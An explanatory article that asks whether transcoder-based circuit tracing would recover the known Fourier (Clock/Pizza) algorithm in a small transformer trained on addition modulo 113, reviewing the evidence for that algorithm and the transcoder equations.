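# Testing circuit tracing on modular-addition transformers whose algorithm is known

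## The question and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Circuit tracing is one of the field's methods. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a version for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The researcher replaces parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to read, then draws a graph of how the substitute's pieces combine to produce the output for one particular input.

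It is hard to check whether such a graph is right, because nobody knows how a large language model really gets from its input to its output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) made the same point about interpretability methods in general, which are difficult to validate "when the true algorithm is unknown". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes evaluation as hard because the field lacks accepted benchmarks, and lists toy models with known mechanisms among the things that might help.

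*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two of the ways to get a network whose mechanism is known. One is to compile a simple program directly into the network's weights, so that the network implements exactly that program. The other is to train a network while forcing its internal steps to follow a structure chosen in advance, which is how Gupta and colleagues built their benchmark. In both cases, a person decides the mechanism beforehand.

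Transformers are the type of network behind present-day language models, and researchers have trained a small one to add numbers modulo 113. It learned its mechanism through ordinary training, and researchers later worked out most of it. Their account of the mechanism is therefore less certain than a compiled program would be, but the network is a more natural test case. A researcher could run circuit tracing on it and compare the result with the known mechanism. This would give some evidence of how well circuit tracing works, but because the network is so small, it would leave open how far to trust graphs of large language models.

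### From 20 + 100 to 7, inside the test model

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. A clock does this with p = 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. With p = 113, 20 + 100 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7. Each of the two numbers can be anything from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough that a researcher can test the network on all of them.

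The best-studied network for this task comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It has one layer of attention and one layer of neurons, and it takes input of the form "a b =".

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens from its vocabulary. In a language model, a token is usually a word or part of a word. In the test model, the tokens are the numbers from 0 to 112 and the equals sign, so the running example consists of the three tokens 20, 100 and "=". Each number is entered as a list with a 1 at that number's position and 0 everywhere else. This format doesn't show that 20 is smaller than 21, or even close to it, so the network has to learn any arithmetic it uses during training.

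The first set of weights turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, its embedding. The network then adds a second learned list that depends on the token's position. The result is the starting value of a running list for each token, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every later layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream is the sum of the two initial lists and the layers' outputs so far.

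An attention head moves information from one token to another. For the token "=", each of the test model's four heads gives each of the three tokens a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to blend the three residual streams. It then transforms the blend and adds the result to the stream at "=". Tokens mix only through attention, and Nanda and colleagues took the network's answer from the position of the equals sign, so the network can compute anything that depends on 20 and 100 together only after the heads have brought both numbers there. In the trained network, nearly all the attention weight goes to the two numbers, and the equals sign itself gets between 0.1% and 0.4% on average.

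The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer comes next and works on each token's stream separately. Each of its 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the stream, adds a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales that neuron's fixed list of 128 output numbers. The layer then adds the 512 scaled lists to the stream.

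Once the attention weights are fixed, ReLU is the only nonlinear step in this model, since everything else is multiplication by constants and addition. ReLU also makes individual neurons significant, because it acts on each one separately and rotating them would change the result. Individual entries of the residual stream have no such significance, since one could rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the network's behavior.

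The last set of weights, the unembedding, turns the 128 numbers at "=" into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit. For 20 + 100, the logit for 7 should be the highest.

If x stands for the residual stream at "=" after the attention heads have added their output, the rest of the computation fits on one line, leaving out the constants:

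$$\text{logits} = W_U\left(x + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\right)$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ holds the input weights of the 512 neurons, $W_{\text{out}}$ holds their output weights, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. With the dimensions above, the network has about 227,000 parameters.

### Circuits, ablation and grokking

A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sparse subgraph of the network's computation. The nodes are units such as single neurons, and the edges represent the causal influence of one unit on another. Which units and edges matter may depend on the input.

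Researchers test whether a component belongs in a circuit by ablating it. They replace its value with zero or with its average over many inputs, then check how much the output changes. If the output barely changes, the network was not relying on that component for the task.

In the formula above, x reaches the unembedding by two routes, through the neurons and straight past them. Nanda and colleagues ablated the direct route by setting it to zero. Accuracy did not change. The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. That is a large relative increase, but both values are close to zero. So the answer to 20 + 100 reaches the logits through the 512 neurons. Circuit tracing replaces a network's neurons with a substitute, and a substitute that got this layer wrong could not get the right answer by another route.

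The network learned its mechanism through grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen data that Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800. It soon got all of these right but still did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first memorises its training pairs, then gradually builds a general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally loses the memorised part under weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training.

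Whether a graph is correct depends on when in training the network was saved. A copy saved after 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data), for example, would contain a mixture of two mechanisms, so a graph showing memorised pairs might be correct. Nanda and colleagues estimate that the network has finished losing the memorised part after about 14,000 of its 40,000 epochs. A late copy is therefore the better one to test, and one is easy to get. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) uses a publicly released training run with the same dimensions, saved at 500 points, and takes its main measurements at epoch 40,000. It also repeats them on six independently trained networks.

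### The output, the algorithm and the description

When someone reports that a tool has shown how a network adds, we should ask whether they checked the network's output, the algorithm that produced it, or the tool's description of that algorithm.

For 20 + 100, the model outputs 113 logits, and the logit for 7 is the largest. This is correct because 120 mod 113 is 7, and the same arithmetic defines the correct answer for all 12,769 input pairs.

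A network's algorithm is the series of steps by which it reaches an answer, and correct outputs do not reveal it. A table with 12,769 stored entries would answer every question as well as a network that computes. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms return the same sorted list. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks solve modular addition with a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong's group called the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

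So knowledge of the algorithm had to come from research on the weights and activations. The finding is fairly robust. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) cites four groups that derived the computation and agreed in outline that the network represents each number by its position on a few circles and combines the positions by trigonometry. But this is a research finding, not an arithmetic fact like 120 leaving a remainder of 7, so if a graph disagreed with it, one would have to consider that the finding might be wrong.

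The description that the tool produces, a graph with nodes and arrows, can be wrong even when the output is right. Suppose the readable substitute had a unit that responded only to the pair (20, 100) and raised the logit for 7. The substitute would answer correctly and the graph would describe the substitute accurately, but it would be a false account of a network that works with circles. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute may use different mechanisms from the original model, so they follow up their graphs with experiments on that model.

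A graph also describes less than an algorithm does. A review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes these graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model computes x + y for any x and y. A graph of 20 + 100 should therefore be compared with the steps that the known algorithm goes through on 20 and 100, not with the general rule. A claim about the general rule would need graphs of many pairs and a way to combine them.

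### Three expectations and a missing experiment

Researchers disagree about how well a method like this would do. Ameisen and colleagues, and many who use their method, treat the graphs as hypotheses about real mechanisms, which they test by disturbing the original network and checking whether it responds as the graph predicts. Olah worries that a substitute trained to use few units at a time can reach the right outputs by different steps from the original network's, and he built a very small example in which one does. Arora and colleagues, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, doubt that the substitute is always needed, because circuits made of the network's own neurons can be about as sparse and many of the substitute's units are near copies of single neurons.

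Much of the criticism of the method comes from people who helped to develop it. Olah co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, and Shabalin and Piotrowski worked on the review with Lindsey and Ameisen.

The modular-addition transformer looks like an obvious place to test the three expectations, but nobody appears to have published the full experiment: training transcoders (the sparse layers that make up the substitute) on this network, drawing the graphs, and comparing them with the known algorithm. In a similar experiment, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) presents a graph of interacting features in a modular-addition transformer and labels the features by their frequencies, using the network's activations on all 113² inputs. But it finds its features without transcoders, so it cannot show what a transcoder would do.

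That leaves two kinds of evidence. The first is measurements from experiments that studied this network with other tools or used transcoders on other networks. The second is derivations, from the known algorithm, of what a graph of 20 + 100 would have to contain. A derivation can show that a faithful graph is possible, or that a certain kind of graph would be wrong. Only the experiment could show which of the possible graphs a transcoder would produce, because that depends on how its training goes.

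## The Fourier algorithm and how firmly it is established

Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds numbers by adding angles on circles. It doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

### Adding by angles

Picture a clock face with 113 marks. The simplest layout would put 20 at mark 20, 21 at mark 21 and so on. The network uses several circles and spaces the numbers differently on each. On the circle with frequency k, each number sits k marks further on than the one before it, so the number a sits at mark k × a after dropping full turns. As an angle, this is $w_k a$, where

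$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Frequencies above 56 mirror lower ones, so only 56 are distinct. The best-studied network uses five of them, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The embedding does the first step. It turns a into the coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for each key frequency, and does the same for b. The network then has to find the coordinates of the combined angle, $w_k(a+b)$. With $\theta_a$ for $w_k a$ and $\theta_b$ for $w_k b$, they follow from two identities:

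$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b + \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b$$

Each term on the right multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Adding and multiplying by constants cannot produce such terms, so this step needs the attention heads, the ReLU neurons or both. A head can multiply because its attention weights depend on the input.

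Next, the output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For any given c, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so ordinary weights are enough here. The result is 1 when c sits exactly at the combined angle and close to −1 when c sits on the opposite side. Finally, the network adds the results from all the circles, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency:

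$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

For 20 + 100, frequency 14 puts 20 at mark 54, because 14 × 20 = 280, which is two full turns and 54 marks. It puts 100 at mark 44. The marks add up to 98, which is where 7 sits, since 14 × 7 = 98. The same thing happens on the other four circles:

| Frequency | Mark of 20 | Mark of 100 | Combined mark, same as 7 | Score of 8 | Score of 23 |
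|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 54 | 44 | 98 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 22 | 110 | 19 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 29 | 32 | 61 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 49 | 19 | 68 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 23 | 2 | 25 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | | | | −1.97 | 2.59 |

(The last column is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) If every $\alpha_k$ is 1, the answer 7 scores 1 on each circle and 5 in total. The answer 8 scores −1.97, although it is next to 7 in ordinary counting. The best-scoring wrong answers are 23 and 104, with 2.59 each. These scores come from the formula, not from a run of the network. The network's weights are not quite equal, and in the neurons' output, the waves at frequencies 42 and 52 are roughly one and a half times as strong as the other three.

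### Why several frequencies

Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts each number at a different mark on its circle. A single circle would therefore give the right answer the highest score, but only narrowly. The right answer scores 1, and the two wrong answers one mark away score 0.998. Which two these are depends on the frequency; at frequency 14, when the right answer is 7, one of them is 15, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn. A network could magnify the gap in scores with very large weights, but weight decay penalises those.

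Adding circles removes the near-ties, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. At frequency 35, the answer 15 scores −0.990. The answer 23 scores high at frequencies 14 and 35 but lower at 52. With all five frequencies, 7 scores 2.41 higher than any other answer.

How many frequencies a network needs depends only weakly on the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered a network that adds up m randomly chosen frequencies with equal weight. They proved that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

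$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, six are. McCracken and colleagues also counted the frequencies in trained networks with moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, and a logarithmic curve fitted the counts very well. They note that a network can solve the task with a single frequency, but such solutions are rare and turn up only at the edge of the training settings they searched.

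### The evidence from the original network

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence that their network works this way. The first is that its representations are periodic. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each, to the embedding. Only 6 of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only 5 of those. The attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. This periodicity would be surprising if the network worked some other way, but periodic representations could support more than one computation, and Nanda and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

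The weights between the neurons and the logits are more informative. Multiplying the neurons' output weights by the unembedding gives a matrix that shows how each of the 512 neurons affects each of the 113 answers. The matrix could have up to 113 independent directions, but it has approximately ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. If the network uses the algorithm, the neurons' combined output along each of these ten directions should follow $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Those functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in these outputs, and the formula for the logits explained 95% of the variance in the logits across all inputs and answers.

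Most individual neurons are also well described by a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, together with products of two of them. The fit explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). They grouped these 433 neurons by frequency, with 44 in the group for frequency 14, for example. Each group's effect on the logits consisted almost entirely of the sine and cosine at its own frequency.

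The strongest evidence comes from ablation:

| Change to the network | Loss (originally about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Several of the simplified versions do better than the original, so whatever the network does outside the key frequencies does not help it add. This also means that the formula describes a simpler network than the one training produced.

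Four more networks with the same design but different random starting points also used the algorithm, with three or four key frequencies each. Removing those frequencies raised the networks' losses to between 6.5 and 11. The frequencies differed from run to run, so a researcher has to measure them for each network.

Results were less clear under other training settings. A network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies, and the logit formula explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, had embeddings that were not concentrated in a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues still conclude that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm.

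### Clock and Pizza

All of this establishes the beginning and end of the computation better than the middle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that networks can compute the same answers from the same circles in different ways. They compared two network designs trained to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other had constant attention, so its heads always gave the two numbers equal weight and could not multiply anything.

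The algorithm described above is the Clock. Zhong and colleagues found that the network with constant attention used the Pizza instead, which starts by averaging the positions of a and b. This gives a point inside the circle:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The point lies at half the combined angle, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the right direction in both cases, because the half turn between them becomes a full turn. Absolute values are enough for the doubling, without multiplying a's coordinates by b's, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value.

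The averaging leaves a mark on the logits:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is 1 when a and b are equal, and it approaches 0 when they sit on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre. With the five key frequencies and equal weights, the Clock formula gives the correct answer, 7, a score of 5 for 60 + 60, 20 + 100 and 58 + 62. The Pizza formula gives it 5, 4.23 and 1.82 respectively, and for 58 + 62 its lead over the best wrong answer shrinks to about 0.25.

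Zhong and colleagues developed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares how small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit. The effects should be the same in a Pizza, because only the average of the embeddings matters, whereas in a Clock the effect of changing a depends on b. The similarity between the effects was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the standard one. The second measure runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 0 when the correct answer's logit depends almost entirely on a − b, as it should in a Pizza. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

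They also reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99.2% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75.5%. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy and three together gave 91.4%, so the circles compensate for one another's weak spots.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention between constant and fully trainable. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock and those with weak attention the Pizza, with a fairly sharp change between the two. In wider networks, this change occurred at stronger attention. Some networks in between may have used a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

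Only 34.31% of their one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy passed the test for using circles, as did around 10% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, since the four largest components of the embedding had to match pure waves almost perfectly. Some networks that failed had embeddings that looked like curves made from waves of several frequencies, so these may still have been periodic. Others had embeddings that looked like lines. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, and it would be unsafe to assume that an unexamined network uses either algorithm.

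### What the neurons do

Zhong and colleagues established that the neurons double the angle by running the network on every input and looking at the result. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that this treats the MLP layer as a black box, as Nanda and colleagues had also done. They wanted to know how 512 ReLU neurons double an angle. Their answer, for networks with constant attention, is that the neurons approximate an integral:

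$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron stands for one value of φ, its phase. The first factor is the neuron's activation, leaving aside the Pizza algorithm's extra factor, and the second is its effect on the answer c. The layer adds up its neurons' contributions, which approximates an integral over φ. The doubled angle appears only in this sum, not in any single neuron.

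For this to work, each neuron's output phase must be twice its input phase, and the phases must be spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues found both in their main network, which adds modulo 59 with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. The sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved upper bounds on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. These bounds were much looser, at 48% to 70%, but below the 100% at which they would be uninformative.

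The account fits many other networks, but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, including the main one. In 100 of them, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, setting aside neurons dominated by a constant. Of those 100 networks, 78 had output phases close to twice the input phases at every key frequency, but only 54 passed the test for evenly spread phases. Even so, the error stayed below 10% for 82% of the network-frequency pairs in these 100 networks.

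Yip and colleagues' main network was supposed to be a Pizza, but the Clock formula fitted its logits better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. This happens because most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. When a and b sit on opposite sides of a circle, doubling the frequency brings them together, so the weaker waves add to the correct answer's score where the main ones fail. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed these doubled frequencies, but thought they played little part in the final predictions. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value part of each ReLU, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.99 for the Pizza formula and 0.85 for the Clock.

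This weakens one piece of the earlier evidence, the finding by Nanda and colleagues that the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits. The formula explained even more of the variance in a network that cannot multiply in its attention heads, so a good fit to the logits does not show where or how the multiplication happens.

### One algorithm or two

Some researchers doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at the input to each neuron just before ReLU. They describe it as the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, both at the neuron's frequency:

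$$\cos(w_k a+\phi_L)+\cos(w_k b+\phi_R)$$

If the two phases are equal in every neuron of a group, two numbers describe the whole group's input, and they match the Pizza's average apart from a factor of 2. Plotted for all input pairs, these numbers fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, four numbers are needed and the points form a torus. In a Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, the points would lie on the rim of a circle, which neurons of this form cannot produce.

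Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the idea on the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. They plotted one frequency group from each network. In both, two dimensions held more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. They then trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks of each design, again modulo 59, and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. If the phases are equal, a and b should be close together. They mostly were, with both constant and trainable attention. The two distributions were very similar, with a distance of about 0.02 on a scale where 0 means identical, though the difference was statistically significant. A network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together produced the torus.

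They conclude from this that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The shared disc is good evidence that the neurons receive much the same input in both designs. But it does not explain why Zhong and colleagues measured a similarity of 99.37% in one network and 33.36% in the other.

The original network's attention heads suggest one. Suppose a head gives weight A to the first number and 1 − A to the second, and would write V(a) or V(b) if it looked at only one of them. Its output is then

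$$A\,V(a)+(1-A)\,V(b)=\tfrac12\big(V(a)+V(b)\big)+\left(A-\tfrac12\right)\big(V(a)-V(b)\big)$$

The first part is the Pizza's average. The second part contains the products that a Clock needs, because A depends on both inputs. This second part vanishes when attention is constant. One head can therefore supply both parts, and the sharper disagreement is over how much the network relies on each.

In the network of Nanda and colleagues, A varies widely, following waves in a and b that can move it nearly all the way from one number to the other. But they found that only two of the four heads multiply, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two vary in opposite directions, so their products cancel, and together they just strengthen all five frequencies. If this is right, no head multiplies at 14, 41 or 42, and the ReLU neurons have to do the multiplication for those frequencies.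 Nanda and colleagues did not test this inference from their measurements, but it suggests that even the original Clock may be partly a Pizza.

Researchers also disagree about how to describe the neurons. Nanda and colleagues described them with products of waves, while McCracken and colleagues found that sums of waves fit the first layer best. Part of the disagreement may arise because Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations after ReLU, while the sums of waves describe the input to ReLU. Applying ReLU to a sum of waves can produce product terms, so both descriptions could be true of the same neuron.

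McCracken and colleagues had earlier proposed a more abstract way to reconcile the accounts, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This cannot work exactly for 113, which is prime, but they argue that the networks do something similar. If the answer is 7, its closest neighbours are 15 and 112 on the frequency-14 circle, and 49 and 78 on the frequency-35 circle. Each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and only 7 is at the centre of all these sets.

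Both the Clock and the Pizza fit this template, as would other ways of combining the circles. That makes the proposal easier to defend than a claim about specific steps, but less useful for checking a graph of those steps. The same work also gives an exception to the claim that networks use only a few frequencies. In one-hidden-layer networks that receive the numbers directly, without a trained embedding, the number of frequencies learned is about half the modulus, which for 113 would mean all 56.

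### A replication from 2026

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) looked for the same waves in networks trained to add modulo 97. In a one-layer transformer, the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's total strength, though one of them was frequency 0, which is a constant. In two networks without attention, with different activation functions, the top five held 74.7% and 75.6%. If the strength were spread evenly over all 49 frequencies, five would hold about 10%.

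Concentration in a few frequencies therefore appears in networks quite unlike the original one. But Manir and Rupa analysed only the embeddings of one trained network of each type, so their result supports the first step of the algorithm but doesn't test the rest. They suggest that attention tends to reduce the number of frequencies the network uses. The transformer was also trained with a different optimiser and much stronger weight decay than the other two networks, and either could be the cause.

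### What a graph can be marked against

It would be unfair to mark a graph wrong for showing averages instead of products on their way into the neurons, or for showing a score that depends on a − b, while researchers still disagree about both. The accounts do share a core. For a network that somebody has already confirmed to use circles, and whose key frequencies they have measured, it consists of these points:

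- The embedding represents each number by its position on a few circles. At frequency 14, the original network has 20 at mark 54 and 100 at mark 44.
- Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and affect the logits at that same frequency.
- Together, the neurons in each frequency group produce the cosine and sine of the combined angle, which for 20 + 100 at frequency 14 is mark 98. The strength of this signal may vary with the pair.
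- The output weights compare that angle with the angle of every possible answer and add up the results across frequencies, which puts 7 ahead of the other 112 answers.

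## How transcoders produce an attribution graph

Nanda and colleagues worked out the Fourier algorithm by hand. Circuit tracing is a more general procedure, and much of it is designed to overcome the difficulty posed by MLP layers.

### Why MLP layers are hard to trace

Suppose a researcher nudges the input of an MLP layer in some direction d and wants to know how far the output moves in another direction u. For a layer of ReLU neurons, the answer per unit of nudge is

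$$u^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\, D(x)\, W_{\text{in}}\, d$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active on the input x and a 0 for each neuron that is not. The weights are fixed, but $D(x)$ changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. An answer that holds for 20 + 100 may therefore not hold for 21 + 100.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example from language in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames helped activate a later feature, but not whether English surnames could do the same on another prompt, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve this, because the average no longer describes any particular prompt.

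One way to avoid this problem is to make every neuron a node in the graph. A neuron's output reaches the next layer through linear steps, so $D(x)$ drops out. But neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things and are rarely zero, so the graph is large and hard to read. An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), finds more interpretable units by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. However, each direction usually combines many neurons, so tracing one SAE feature to another through an MLP layer involves $D(x)$ again.

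### The transcoder's equations

A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the layer's input, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's prediction of the layer's true output y, and z holds the activations of the transcoder's features. Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to $\hat{y}$ in proportion to its activation.

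A transcoder has the same form as an MLP layer, but it has many more units and uses few of them at a time. According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' (2025) paper on *circuit-tracer*, a widely used circuit-tracing library, a sparse dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as its input has numbers. The modular-addition network has a residual stream of 128 numbers, so its transcoder would have at least 4,096 features in place of the MLP layer's 512 neurons.

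Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to minimise

$$\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The transcoder's training loss has two terms. The first is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the true output and the predicted one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse prediction. The original network stays unchanged during training.

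The function f turns negative values into zero, and researchers use three main versions of it. Suppose that four features have the values 3, 1, −2 and 0.5 before f acts on them (their preactivations):

| Function | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep every positive value | 3, 1, 0, 0.5 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | Keep a value only if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
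| TopK, k = 2 | Keep the k largest values, if positive | 3, 1, 0, 0 |

With ReLU, the penalty on total activation also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. JumpReLU can set weak activations to zero without shrinking strong ones, but it still needs a penalty, and we can't predict how many features a given penalty will leave active. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of active features.

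### From one layer to several

Now take a feature s in one layer and a feature t in a later layer, at the same token. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of s to t is

$$z_s \times (d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of s, $d_s$ its decoder direction and $e_t$ the encoder direction of t. The activation depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. This split was their main reason for using transcoders, since it separates the general connection between two features from its importance on one input.

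"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" trained transcoders for three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison of random features, it judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable. In that small test, the transcoder's features were about as interpretable as the SAE's.

Dunefsky and colleagues gave each layer a separate transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ,

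$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Each feature now has one encoder direction and several decoder directions. The training loss adds up the errors in all L layers and a new sparsity penalty over all N features in each layer:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

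Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates a count of active features. The norm $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the combined length of the feature's decoder directions. Without it, training could avoid the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder directions long.

The main benefit of the CLT is shorter paths. Language models often repeat or amplify the same information over many layers, and per-layer transcoders represent every repetition. For a prompt that asks for the country of Copenhagen, the graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. On another analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge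 that the shorter path may be less faithful. If the model passes the information through seven layers, the CLT skips real steps.

In the modular-addition network, the sum over layers has only one term, so a CLT is the same thing as a per-layer transcoder.

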